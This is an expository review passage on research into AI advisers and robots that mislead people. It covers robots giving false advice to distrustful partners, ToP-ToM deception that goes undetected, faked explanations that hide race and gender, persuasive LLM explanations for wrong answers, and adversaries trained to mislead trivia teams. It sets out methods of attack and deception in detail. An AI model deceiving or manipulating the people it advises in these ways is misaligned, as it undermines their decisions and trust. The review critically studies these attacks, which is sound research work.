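| Task and bonus | The opposite | −833 | 0.35 |
| Task and bonus | Decides alone | −763 | 0.35 |

The bonus prevented the fall in trust with a contrary person but lowered the team's score by 65 points. It improved both trust and the score with someone who decided alone. A robot that correctly assumed the person would decide alone did better still, scoring −711 without any bonus. Giving bad advice is thus risky, because the result depends on how the person behaves. Every person in this study was simulated, and Guo and colleagues cite research on interactions between people as evidence that people do the opposite of what they are told.

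The size of their bonus was arbitrary. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, found a way to limit what such a bonus costs. They assign a value Φ to every state of trust, and at each step the robot receives

γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

where γ is the discount factor. Added up over the whole task, with the usual discounting, the intermediate values cancel and only the first and last remain. The robot therefore can't collect extra reward by repeatedly damaging and repairing trust. If the designer limits how much the final values can differ, the loss in task performance can't exceed a chosen amount.

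In another simulation, allowing a loss of 30 points made the robot give truthful advice at some levels of trust where it would otherwise have misled the person. Allowing a loss of 300 points, slightly less than the loss from three unprotected encounters with a threat, made it truthful at most levels. The method can also steer trust towards any level the designer chooses. If that level is above the robot's real reliability, the robot will act to make the person overtrust it.

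### ToP-ToM and deception that nobody discovers

Rewarding a robot for being trusted doesn't necessarily make it honest. Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) studied this in *ToP-ToM*, using a simulated card game called Cheat. An opponent lays cards face down and claims what they are, and the robot advises its human partner whether to call the bluff. The partner doesn't realise that the robot knows whether the opponent is cheating.

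A robot rewarded only for the team's progress learned to give false advice to partners who distrusted it. Yu and colleagues call their alternative a trust-aware policy with theory of mind, meaning that the robot estimates what its partner believes about it. Its reward is:

R = −0.1 · ΔC₁ + 0.1 · ΔC₂ + δ · T

ΔC₁ and ΔC₂ are the changes in the number of cards held by the partner and the opponent, and T is estimated trust, between 0 and 1. The switch δ is 1 when T is below one half and 0 when T is above it. Trust therefore affects the reward only when it is low, which is when reverse psychology would work. A comparison robot received the trust bonus at all times.

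The table shows how often each robot successfully used false advice to steer a distrustful partner, and how often partners made the right call:

| Robot's reward | False advice, opponent cheating | False advice, opponent honest | Right calls, low trust | Right calls, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team progress only | 3,484 | 454 | 73% | 74% |
| Trust at all times | 1,338 | 1,547 | 54% | 68% |
| ToP-ToM | 192 | 1,468 | 42% | 63% |

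If the robot advises against calling a cheating opponent, a distrustful partner calls anyway, and the revealed cards expose the false advice. If the robot advises calling an honest opponent, the partner lets the claim pass, the cards stay face down and the false advice stays hidden. ToP-ToM nearly eliminated the kind of false advice that could be exposed, but used the hidden kind more than three times as often as the robot rewarded only for winning. In the simulation, trust changes only when the partner calls and sees the cards, so a reward for trust does not discourage deception that stays hidden.

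Yu and colleagues conclude that ToP-ToM balances performance and trust well. But when trust was low, partners made the right call less often with ToP-ToM than with random advice, which gave 53 per cent. The simulation also leaves out the collapse of trust that the method is meant to prevent. Simulated partners never suspect deception, and when they see that advice was false, they lose no more trust than they gain from equivalent good advice. Yu and colleagues tested ToP-ToM only in simulation and left experiments with people for future work.

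### Where helpful adaptation becomes manipulation

A machine can adapt to a person's trust without trying to change it. *Trust-Preserved Human-Robot Shared Autonomy enabled by Bayesian Relational Event Modeling* (Li and Zhang, 2023) describes rescue robots that estimate trust from the pattern and timing of a person's commands. In the simplest version, a robot the person distrusts is more likely to obey an instruction that conflicts with its own plan. If it refuses, it tells the person and can give a reason. But Li and Zhang also want robots to build and repair trust, and researchers disagree about how far a robot may go in influencing people.

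Chen and colleagues describe the table-clearing robot's deliberate failures as calibrating trust. Guo, Shi and Yang call the robot that misleads contrary people manipulative and try to correct its behaviour, although it too serves the team's goal. Yu and colleagues consider false advice the best policy when trust is low and the partner won't find out.

In *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, Losey and Sadigh (2019) defend misleading behaviour that makes people more active, for instance in rehabilitation, where a robot that helps too much can hold patients back. Ten volunteers balanced a simulated pendulum with a robot that sometimes pushed it off balance at the start so that they would take over. The volunteers did more of the work, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time. They felt they understood this robot about as well as one that always helped, but wrongly believed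 that its goal was not to keep the pendulum upright.

One test for manipulation is whose goal the influence serves. In another example from Losey and Sadigh, a robot that could carry two plates brings only one, so that the person thinks carrying is hard for it and fetches two more. This robot fails the test, because its score rises from 2.4 to 2.8 while the person's falls from 4 to 2. The robot that drops bottles to save a wine glass passes, because it and the person share the goal of keeping the glass intact. However, the robot that uses reverse psychology also passes, since it has the same reward as the person. The test also relies on the designer's reward table, which may not match what the person cares about.

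Disclosure is a stricter test, and the table-clearing robot fails it. The robot gives a false impression of how well it handles bottles so that people make a sensible decision about the glass. Chen and colleagues point out that their arm couldn't speak. A robot with a screen could display "I drop the glass nine times in ten", which would be true, and the team wouldn't lose any bottles. The best argument for deliberate failure is that people might ignore the message, but nobody has compared the two methods on this task.

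Consent could make some deliberate errors acceptable even if each one isn't announced. Amara, Boris and Chen, the customs analysts, might agree that their adviser will sometimes give a wrong recommendation, as a drill, on a container that inspectors have already checked, and that they will be told afterwards. They would know about the practice and its limits, but not when a drill was happening. The simulated person at the table has not agreed to any such arrangement.

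It is harder to say whether people would endorse the robot's behaviour once they knew about it. Someone whose glass would otherwise have broken might well approve. But a person might let the robot take the can only because they didn't mind losing the fish, having always intended to pick up the glass themselves. If the robot misread that person, they would watch three bottles fall unnecessarily. Either person might also begin to doubt that the robot's later failures were real, and the trust model doesn't account for this doubt. Losey and Sadigh's survey covered what people thought the robot wanted and how they adapted, but not whether they approved. Researchers could find out by telling participants afterwards which failures were deliberate, asking whether they would accept such a robot, and then observing how they rely on it in another round.

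## Testing attacks on an AI adviser's answers and explanations

An attacker can influence people through a machine adviser by corrupting its answers or altering its explanations. Corrupted answers can make people stop relying on a good adviser. Altered explanations can persuade people to accept wrong advice or reject correct advice, without any change to the answers themselves. Researchers have tested both attacks on people in online tasks where mistakes had little or no consequence for them.

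### Attacking the answers people feel sure about

Lu and colleagues tested whether an attacker does more damage by choosing carefully which answers to corrupt. Participants sorted photographs of birds into nine groups, such as sparrows and gulls, with advice from an image classifier that was right on 96 per cent of test images. To make the classifier err, the researchers added faint noise to a photograph using projected gradient descent, which changes the pixels in small steps that each push the classifier towards a chosen wrong label. The attacker needs full access to the classifier to calculate these steps.

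Earlier research had suggested that people judge a machine by whether it agrees with them on cases they find easy. If the adviser calls an obvious gull a sparrow, the viewer knows it is wrong, but a wrong label on an obscure bird may pass unnoticed. The attacker therefore also needs to know which images people find easy. To find out, Lu and colleagues asked 179 people to label 20 images each without advice, and scored each image by how far people agreed:

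s = people who gave the most common answer ÷ all people who labelled the image

They then trained a second network to predict from the image alone whether people would find it easy (s above the median). This network was right for 87 per cent of test images.

The main experiment had usable data from 225 other people, who each labelled 26 birds. For every bird they gave their own answer, saw the classifier's answer and then gave a final one. Five of the first 16 images were attacked. For some participants these were picked at random, and for others they were the five that the network rated most likely to be easy. Lu and colleagues also varied the wrong label, which was either random or the one that the bird resembled least by the classifier's measure. The last ten images had no attacks, and the classifier was right on all of them. They were neither very easy nor very hard, so trust had room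 to affect people's choices.

Attacks on easy images did somewhat more damage than random attacks:

| Measure | Effect of attacking easy images instead of random ones | p | Variance explained (η²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust rating | Lower, not quite significant | 0.07 | 0.015 |
| Reliance fraction | Lower | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| Switch fraction | No significant difference | | |

The choice of images thus accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in reliance between participants, equivalent to a gap of roughly 0.3 standard deviations between the two groups. The gap in trust was slightly smaller. The specific wrong label the classifier gave made no significant difference.

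The lack of an effect on switching weakens the result, because the reliance fraction, unlike the switch fraction, also counts images that people labelled correctly before they saw any advice. Part of the gap in reliance could have arisen because one group happened to recognise more of the birds. But each person disagreed with the adviser on only some of the ten images, so the switch fraction is noisy and could easily miss a modest effect.

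The experiment also had no group that worked without attacks, so it doesn't show how much the attacks lowered trust overall. Half of the first 16 images were easy, so a random attack hit two or three easy ones on average. The experiment therefore compared five obvious errors with two or three, and people may just have reacted to the number of errors they noticed. Either way, an attacker who wanted Amara, Boris and Chen to give up on their customs adviser would tamper with scans that they can read at a glance, such as a container full of tyres.

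### Weighing each attack against its cost

Every attack carries some cost, such as the risk of discovery. Lu and colleagues therefore designed an attacker that decides before each task whether an attack is worthwhile. Its total score is

U = w_a · (answers accepted) + w_r · (answers rejected) − c · (attacks)

In the tests, w_a was 0, w_r was 0.5, and the cost c ranged from 0 to 0.3. At a cost of 0.2, an attack is worthwhile only if it leads to an average of at least 0.4 extra rejections, immediately or on later tasks.

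The attacker estimates trust with a hidden Markov model like the one Li and colleagues fitted to records of accepted and rejected advice. This version accounts for whether people will probably find the task easy and whether the attacker corrupts the answer. Before each task, the attacker's planner compares the predicted score with and without an attack. The time needed for an exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of remaining tasks, so the planner plans only two tasks ahead. It has no information about the later task, so it uses an even chance that people will find that task easy.

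Lu and colleagues tested this planner only on simulated users. In one test, the simulated users followed a hidden Markov model fitted to data from the first 16 images of the real experiment. The planner learned from 500 simulated users, who each did 20 tasks with attacks on half of them, and was then tested on new users. They compared it with four simple policies: never attack, always attack, attack at random half of the time, and attack every task that people should find easy. When the penalty for each attack was small, the planner did about as well as always attacking, and when it was large, about as well as never attacking. At moderate penalties it beat all four policies. But the simulated users followed the same kind of model that the planner used to predict them, so the test shows how well the method works when its assumptions are right.

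Another test used two invented types of person, with these chances of accepting an answer:

| | Easy task, no attack | Easy task, attack | Hard task, no attack | Hard task, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Willing | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Each rejection is worth 0.5, so attacking an easy task gains 0.35 from a willing person but only 0.05 from a sceptic. An attacker who can't tell them apart gains an average of 0.2 from attacking an easy task and 0.075 from a hard one. If each attack carries a penalty of 0.1, this attacker should attack only the easy tasks, while one who has identified a sceptic should stop attacking. The planner again beat the simple policies, but the simulated people never lose trust because their choices depend only on the current task. The test therefore doesn't show that an attacker could reduce trust over time.

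The scoring formula also gives the attacker credit for every rejection, even when the person rightly overrules a corrupted answer. The attacker would score highly against someone who did this every time, even though that person made no mistakes. An attacker who wanted to cause bad decisions would have to count only rejections of right answers and acceptances of wrong ones.

### Hiding the reasons people object to

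Early attacks on explanations used simpler methods. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) studied a program that predicts whether a defendant released on bail will flee or commit another crime. People deciding whether to use such a program often can't inspect it, and may instead see a short list of if-then rules that imitates it. The usual test of these rules is fidelity, the share of cases in which they give the same prediction as the program.

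The rules can have high fidelity without using the same information as the program. Suppose every container from one port travels with a single shipping line that serves no other port. If a program flags containers by port, an explanation that mentions only the shipping line will match the program's decisions in every case. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can have perfect fidelity and still conceal a feature users would reject. If the two features correspond only approximately, the explanation loses some fidelity, but users may not mind a small loss.

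Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a program should use. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender and to consider earlier spells in jail and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a program that used race and gender but neither of the two facts the students most wanted included. It was right in 83 per cent of cases. They also produced three explanations of the program by searching for rules that included or left out particular facts. All three had a fidelity between 97 and 99 per cent.

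In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either the program's real rules or one of the explanations. They then said whether they would trust the program enough to deploy it:

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail record and missed court dates | Would deploy the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real rules | Included | Left out | 9.1% |
| Explanation | Included | Included | 10% |
| Explanation | Left out | Left out | 70% |
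| Explanation | Left out | Included | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so 9.1 per cent is probably one person in eleven. Even with groups this small, the difference between the top and bottom halves of the table is too large to attribute to chance, but the difference between 70 and 88 per cent could easily be chance. Warning people that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes did not prevent the effect. When the remaining six students could ask the program for different explanations, such as one broken down by race, only one of them trusted it. This suggests that letting people explore the explanations could be a defence, but six people are too few to establish that.

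The attack requires little technical access. The attacker needs the program's predictions, a survey of what people want to see, and control over the explanation. The students made one judgement about the program as a whole, so the experiment doesn't show how a misleading explanation affects decisions about individual defendants.

### Fitting explanations to people's reactions

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied individual decisions and replaced the survey with a model of how people react. Their explanations give each feature of a case a number for how strongly it supposedly pushed the adviser towards one answer or the other. LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods, produce genuine explanations of this kind.

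Li and Yin used four tasks: judging whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a text is biased and whether a text is toxic. For each task, 42 to 80 people each judged 15 cases with the help of an adviser's recommendation and an explanation. Li and Yin left some explanations genuine and randomly removed or exaggerated the role of certain features in others, to see how people would respond. They then trained a small neural network to predict each decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation.

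To manipulate someone, the attacker picks a target decision and looks for the explanation e′ that makes it most likely:

minimise Loss( H(x, y, e′), target ), where the numbers in e′ must add up to a total that supports y

Here x is the case, y is the adviser's recommendation and H is the behaviour model. The loss is high when H gives the target decision a low probability.

Suppose the adviser recommends opening a container, mainly because of the density of the cargo (+0.5) and the route (+0.2), while the paperwork counts slightly against opening it (−0.1). An attacker who wants Chen to pass the container could display +0.1 for density, +0.7 for the route and −0.7 for the paperwork. The total is still positive, so the explanation supports "open", but Chen may overrule the adviser if she cares most about paperwork.

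The constraint stops the explanation from openly contradicting the recommendation, but it does not require the explanation to reflect the adviser's real reasons. Li and Yin started each search from random numbers and never used the adviser's inner workings, so the reasons given are invented and chosen for their effect on the reader.

Li and Yin first tried this with a harmful aim, to make people's decisions less fair. In the income task, the target was "high" for every man and "low" for every woman. In the reoffending task, it was "will reoffend" for every Black defendant and "won't reoffend" for every white one. For the texts, the target depended on political leaning or on the race of the people being attacked. They measured fairness by comparing the two groups' false positive and false negative rates. New participants saw the same recommendations with either manipulated explanations or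 genuine ones from LIME or SHAP.

Li and Yin then used the method to help people. They combined people's independent judgements with the adviser's answers to get a decision that was usually better than either, and made that decision the target. These were the results for both aims:

| | Income | Reoffending | Biased text | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's accuracy | 76% | 62% | 79% | 86% |
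| People used to fit the behaviour model | 78 | 80 | 72 | 42 |
| Accuracy of the behaviour model | 74% | 79% | 65% | 76% |
| Harmful aim: false positives less fair | Yes (p < 0.05) | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not reported as significant | Marginal (p < 0.1) |
| Harmful aim: false negatives less fair | Not reported as significant | Not reported as significant | Yes (p < 0.01) | Not reported as significant |
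| Helpful aim: decisions more accurate | Yes | Yes | Yes | No clear change |

Every task showed some sign of less fair decisions, but none showed a clear effect on both measures. Effect sizes appear only in charts, and each group had 59 to 92 people. Three of the eight results were clear, which is more than chance would normally produce, so manipulation probably did affect decisions. Manipulation doesn't seem to require accurate predictions about individuals. The behaviour model was least accurate for biased text, where guessing would predict half of the decisions correctly, yet that task gave the strongest statistical evidence of harm.

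In the toxicity task, people were right more than 80 per cent of the time with genuine explanations, which left little room for improvement. The gains in the other three tasks came from explanations that were as invented as the harmful ones. Li and Yin compared these explanations with LIME and SHAP, but not with the simpler and more honest option of showing people the combined answer.

For both aims, participants rated manipulated and genuine explanations about equally for transparency, usefulness, clarity, satisfaction, trust and agreement with their own reasoning. Each participant saw only one kind of explanation, so had nothing to compare it with, and the survey didn't ask whether the explanations looked altered. The data therefore support a narrower claim than Li and Yin's conclusion that people generally fail to notice anything abnormal. Still, the similar ratings mean that a team's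 satisfaction with the explanations it receives is poor evidence that they are genuine.

### Persuasive explanations for wrong answers

Language models can write fluent explanations with examples, statistics and references. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested whether such explanations keep people's trust when the answer is wrong. They had earlier simulated how the timing of attacks affects trust, but this experiment used real participants. Their attacker controls only the explanation, and could do so by planting instructions in the prompt, training the model on malicious examples, or rewriting the text before it reaches the screen.

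The experiment had 205 participants, recruited from a US university and Amazon's online labour market. Each saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions from a standard collection, along with an answer and an explanation written by the language model Llama 3.3. Ten answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each explanation from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason for the rating, but they didn't answer the questions themselves.

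Fan and colleagues instructed the model to combine one of seven kinds of reasoning with one of three kinds of evidence, one of three tones and one of two formats. They discarded the least convincing results. In a sample question about what keeps food out of the larynx, the program gave the answer "upward movement of the epiglottis", although the epiglottis folds down. The explanation began with a sympathetic remark about how overwhelming biology can feel, compared the epiglottis to a smart lid and cited a well-known physiology textbook.

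These were the average trust ratings:

| | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings | 4.43 | 4.81 |
| **By stated reason** | | |
| The explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Attitude to AI | 4.03 | 3.98 |
| **By difficulty** | | |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Hard questions | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| **By subject** | | |
| Biology and medicine | 5.10 | 4.76 |
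| Business | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Physics and engineering | 4.68 | 4.76 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

In Fan and colleagues' study, people trusted wrong answers less than right ones, by about 0.37 points or a fifth of a standard deviation across all ratings. The researchers report that trust was almost equal, but this holds only for the 65 per cent of ratings in which people gave the explanation as their reason, where the gap was 0.06 and not significant. That subset isn't a fair sample, because people chose their reason after reading the explanation. Someone who recognised a wrong answer could name their own knowledge as the reason, which would remove their low rating from the comparison.

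A gap of 0.37 is still small for a choice between right and wrong, and on hard questions it reversed. People rated wrong answers higher than right ones in medicine and business, where an attack could do serious damage. They may have known too little about these subjects to check the answers, or the wrong options may have sounded more plausible. The main comparison also can't show how much the persuasive writing added, because it compares wrong answers with right ones rather than persuasive and plain explanations of the same wrong answer.

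Explanations with references or statistics earned more trust than those without in nearly every subject, and a neutral tone usually worked better than flattery or sympathy. Fan and colleagues also rank specific combinations of style, and wrong answers in the top-ranked combination scored 0.91 points above right answers. But each of the 126 combinations had only about 45 ratings of wrong answers, so some of the ranking is probably due to chance. The broader finding that explanations persuade best when they read like expert writing is more dependable.

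The effect also varied with age and education. Participants aged 18 to 24 rated wrong answers only 0.14 points below right ones, while the gap was between 0.48 and 0.60 for those aged 25 to 64. The gap was 0.19 for people with some college education, 0.26 for those with only a high school diploma, and nearly 0.6 for those with a bachelor's or master's degree. The age and education differences may partly overlap, since many of the youngest participants were probably students who had not yet finished a degree. The tests of these differences also treat each person's roughly 37 ratings as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

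Fan and colleagues also describe people with high initial trust in AI as especially vulnerable, but their ratings don't show this. People who said they strongly trusted AI rated their trust in wrong answers at 4.61 and in right ones at 5.78, so they told the two apart better than any other group. They also trusted wrong answers less than people who only "somewhat" trusted AI, who rated them at 4.80. However, the number of ratings suggests that the strongly trusting group contained about five people, so its results are weak evidence in either direction.

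Whether the previous answer was right or wrong had almost no effect on the next rating, and average trust fell by only 0.005 points per question. Participants rated each explanation separately, and the procedure didn't include telling them which answers were wrong. Someone who never learns of an error has little reason to lower their trust, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the models in which trust carries over from one task to the next. Longer runs of low ratings did predict a lower rating on the next question, though this may only show that some people gave low ratings throughout.

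### What each attacker must know and control

The four attacks require very different access:

| Experiment | The attacker must know | The attacker must control | Test on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | How the classifier works, and which images people find easy | The images | 225 people, 26 images each |
| Lakkaraju and Bastani | The program's predictions, and which features people want or reject | The explanation of the whole program | 41 people, one judgement each |
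| Li and Yin | Each case and recommendation, and how people have reacted to explanations | The explanation of each case | 59 to 92 people per group, 15 cases each |
| Fan and colleagues | Which answers are wrong, and what kind of writing convinces people | The text shown with each answer | 205 people, 40 ratings each |

The attacker in the bird experiment most resembles a smuggler's accomplice who can alter a scanner's input but has no access to the adviser's software. The accomplice would struggle to get the full knowledge of the classifier that the experiment assumed. A vendor or intruder who controls the analysts' screen could carry out the attacks on explanations, perhaps without understanding the adviser at all. Checking whether the adviser's recommendations had changed would not reveal these attacks.

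The record of past decisions is the most valuable resource for Li and Yin's attacker. Li and Yin used between 630 and 1,200 decisions per task, a number that three customs analysts would reach within four days if each judged 100 containers a day. If the explanations in the analysts' log were all genuine, it would be less useful than Li and Yin's data, because the attacker also needs to see how people respond to altered explanations.

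Fan and colleagues' attacker can do harm only when the adviser is already wrong, which is 14 times in 100 for the customs adviser. An attacker who also controlled the answers could choose which containers the adviser misjudged and then supply convincing reasons. Combining the two attacks would probably be more dangerous than using either alone, but none of the four experiments did so.

These experiments are also a poor basis for predicting what would happen over months of work. Fan and colleagues expect persuasive explanations to have at least as much effect in real systems, where people work under time pressure and see more than plain text. But professionals know their subject better than most online participants, and they may eventually find out which decisions were wrong. In the customs hall, analysts who opened a harmless container because of an explanation would soon discover the mistake,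 but they usually wouldn't find out if they had passed a bad one.

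## Testing whether a machine teammate could mislead its team

Lu and colleagues' attacker planned ahead, but only against simulated users. Such a planner may need hundreds of thousands of practice rounds to find a good strategy, far more than volunteers can supply. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, therefore trained one program against another and tested only the finished strategy on people.

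### An adversary trained on a model of human choice

The researchers first recorded people's choices in a task where nobody was trying to influence them. They used these records to train a recurrent neural network, a program that reads events in order and keeps a running summary of them, to predict a person's next choice. A second program, the adversary, then played against this network and used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to learn which moves produced the choices it was rewarded for. Finally, the adversary played against people.

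In the first task, people chose between a left and a right square 100 times and sometimes earned a cent. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether either square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, but its goal was to make people prefer one of them, the target. The 157 participants chose the target 70 per cent of the time. In simulations, the adversary rewarded the target several times in a row until the player settled on it, and then placed rewards on the other square when the player was unlikely to choose it. Every reward a person saw was real, so checking each one would not have revealed the manipulation.

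The adversary had to be trained on a model of the right kind of learner. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each choice. This adversary steered 73 per cent of a Q-learner's choices to the target, but only 58 per cent of the choices made by the network that imitated people.

In the second task, people pressed a key for a common signal and held back for a rare one, which made up 10 per cent of 350 trials. The adversary could change only the order of the signals, and it received no information about how the person was responding. People made an average of 11.7 errors with the adversary's order and 9.5 with a random one. The 23 per cent increase must come from the order, because both groups saw the same number of each signal.

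The third task was a two-player trust game. In each of ten rounds, an investor received 20 units and chose how many to pass to a trustee. The experimenter tripled that amount, and the trustee chose how much to return. Investors who received a larger share back usually invested more in the next round. Dezfouli and colleagues fitted their network to data from 232 investors who had received random repayments. They then trained two adversaries to play the trustee, one to maximise its own earnings and one to equalise the two players' earnings. The first played against 209 people and the second against 155.

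The selfish trustee started with high repayments, cut them sharply later and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested only a little at first, it sometimes returned three quarters of the tripled amount, which would be 9 of 12 units on an investment of 4. The selfish trustee earned significantly more than a trustee that made random repayments. The fair trustee also repaid generously early on but kept repaying, and the gap between the players' earnings was smaller than with random repayments.

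The trust game is a weaker test of planning than the task with the rare signal. A trustee that repays at random returns half of what it receives on average, while one that always returned a quarter would keep 50 per cent more of each investment and earn more overall unless people cut their investments by at least a third. The selfish trustee could therefore have beaten the random one without building trust first. To isolate the effect of timing, the researchers would have had to compare the selfish trustee with one that made the same repayments in random order.

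All the adversaries also relied on a model fitted to people who had not been manipulated. A planned sequence can lead people into situations that were absent from the model's training data, where its predictions may be poor. The adversary in the first task steered 76 per cent of the network's choices but only 70 per cent of people's, although Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that the two groups of participants may simply have differed.

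### A trivia team with a hostile member

Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, applied the same idea to teams. They recruited 75 university students, who played 25 rounds of trivia in teams of three with an AI assistant. The students didn't know that the assistant would turn against them. Each round had four steps:

1. The players chose an easy, medium or hard question.
2. Each player answered alone and rated their confidence.
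3. The players saw the assistant's answer, discussed the question by text chat, and each divided influence points among the four members, including themselves.
4. They saw the right answer and their score.

The assistant gave only an answer, with no explanation or chat messages. It was right 75 per cent of the time in the first ten rounds, and in the last fifteen it chose its answers to harm the team.

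The players' points form an influence matrix A with three rows, one per player, and four columns, one per member. If pⱼ is 1 when member j is right and 0 otherwise, then

Score = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · pⱼ

Suppose Amara, Boris and Chen, the customs analysts, play a round with their adviser. Boris and the adviser are right, and the points are as follows:

| | To Amara (wrong) | To Boris (right) | To Chen (wrong) | To the adviser (right) | On right answers |
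|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From Amara | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| From Boris | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| From Chen | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The team scores 1.7 out of a possible 3. If the machine adviser had been wrong and the points had stayed the same, the team would have scored 0.8. A wrong answer from the machine lowers the team's score by three times the machine's average weight, here 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, regardless of who else is right.

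### How the attacker chose between right and wrong answers

Before answering, the attacker knew the correct answer and each player's answer. When it answered wrongly on purpose, it gave the same answer as the player who had been most accurate so far, if that player was wrong in this round. The players then saw their most accurate teammate and the machine agree, which could draw points away from anyone who was right.

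To decide when to do this, the attacker used one of two trust models. The first extended Guo and Yang's Beta model, which counts successes and failures. In the extended model, each player keeps a separate count for every member, including themselves, and the trust levels are scaled to add up to one. Players can also react differently to the machine's successes and failures than to other people's. After the tenth round, Musaffar and colleagues estimated how strongly players reacted to each.

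The second was a small neural network that predicted the whole influence matrix. Its inputs were the round number, who was right in the current round and how accurate each member had been over the previous five rounds. Players didn't yet know who was right when they divided their points, but correctness served as a stand-in for confidence because people who are right tend to be more confident.

Before each answer, a planner compared the predicted results of answering rightly and wrongly. To save computing time, it always gave the right answer when all three players were right, and a wrong one when all three were wrong. The two versions of the planner differed in more than their trust model:

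| | Beta model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in each round | Expected score without the machine, minus expected score with it | Minus the team's expected score |
| Planning | To the end of the game | Five rounds ahead |
| Extra term in the reward | Penalty based on the ratio of right and wrong answers | None |
| Teams | 12 | 13 |

An example suggests why the Beta planner needed a penalty. Suppose the machine was right in eight of the first ten rounds and each player in four, and successes and failures count equally. The machine's weight is then 0.375, so a wrong answer now loses the team 1.1 points. If one player is right in this round, the machine's weight in the next round will be 0.360 after a wrong answer and 0.385 after a right one. Even if the machine planned to answer wrongly in all fourteen remaining rounds, this loss of influence would reduce the later damage by only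 about 0.9 points in total. The planner would therefore do best to answer wrongly straight away instead of timing its wrong answers strategically. It would have more reason to hold back if people reacted more strongly to failures.

### Scores under attack

Musaffar and colleagues compared each group's average score in the last fifteen rounds with its average in the first ten. According to their 2025 text, scores fell significantly with the neural network attacker (p < 0.01). They also fell with the Beta attacker, but not significantly (p = 0.12). The neural network attacker did significantly more damage than the Beta attacker (p < 0.05).

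Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) published a revised version, also called *Learning to Lie*, at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). An unofficial summary of that version on the website Paper Notes gives the falls as 24 per cent for the neural network attacker and 15 per cent for the Beta attacker. The p-values in the summary match those in the 2025 text but the percentages do not, so the percentages are less certain than the p-values.

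The two versions differ more in their assessment of the Beta model. In the 2025 version, it predicted the team's score slightly better than a rule that gave everyone equal weight, but predicted the influence matrix worse. The 2026 abstract states that the neural network is still the most accurate but that the psychology-based model "does not lag too far behind". The summary describes a revised trust equation and ranks it above equal weights. Since the number of teams and the p-values are unchanged, the revised equation was probably fitted to the old sessions. A better fit to those sessions doesn't show that the attack would work better.

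The significant difference between the attackers doesn't show that the better trust model caused more damage, because the planners also had different rewards and looked ahead by different distances. The neural network attacker may simply have given more wrong answers. The trend in the players' points fits this explanation, because trust in the machine fell more steeply with that attacker.

### How far scores would fall without manipulation

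Any machine that became less accurate after the tenth round would lower the team's score. If a is the average weight that players give the machine, q its accuracy and h the players' accuracy, the expected score is

3 · [ a · q + (1 − a) · h ]

This assumes that players divide their points the same way whoever is right. The players' accuracy is about 0.43, estimated from a table of results by difficulty and weighted by the number of questions at each level. The table covers only 375 rounds, as many as 15 teams would play, so the estimate may not be exact for all 25 teams.

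Suppose the machine's weight is 0.3. These are the expected scores for different kinds of machine after the tenth round:

| | Machine's weight | Machine's accuracy | Expected score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As accurate as before | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1.58 | |
| Less accurate, trusted as before | 0.3 | 0.40 | 1.26 | −20% |
| Less accurate, trusted less | 0.1 | 0.40 | 1.28 | −19% |
| Even less accurate, trusted as before | 0.3 | 0.33 | 1.20 | −24% |
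| Ignored completely | 0 | Any | 1.29 | −18% |

A fall in accuracy from 0.75 to 0.40 lowers the score by 20 per cent even if trust does not change. An accuracy of 0.33 would produce the whole 24 per cent drop reported for the neural network attacker, and an accuracy of 0.49 would produce the 15 per cent drop reported for the Beta attacker.

These accuracies are plausible. If three players were each right 43 per cent of the time, independently of each other, all of them would be right in 8 per cent of rounds and all wrong in 19 per cent. The planner's fixed rules would then keep the machine's accuracy between 0.08 and 0.81, and an accuracy of 0.40 would mean right answers in 44 per cent of the remaining rounds. *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026), a later paper on the same 25 teams, describes the individual rounds as mostly benign,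 although 15 of every 25 belonged to the attack, which suggests that the adversary often answered correctly.

The last row of the table shows that a team that ignored the machine from the eleventh round would still lose 18 per cent, because the machine had been much more accurate than its teammates. On these figures, most of the fall came from losing the machine's accurate advice, and only a small part from being misled. Fan and colleagues found something similar in their formulas for the timing of attacks, where a person who needs the machine suffers most by abandoning it.

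The exact split depends on what share of the points given to people is assumed to land on right answers. Players who know the answer are probably more confident, and if their teammates notice, that share will be higher than 43 per cent. If it were 55 per cent, the team's score would fall by 17 per cent if the machine became less accurate but was trusted as before, and by 10 per cent if the team ignored the machine. A larger share of the damage would then come from following bad advice, but a machine that merely got worse would still cause a fall about as large as those reported.

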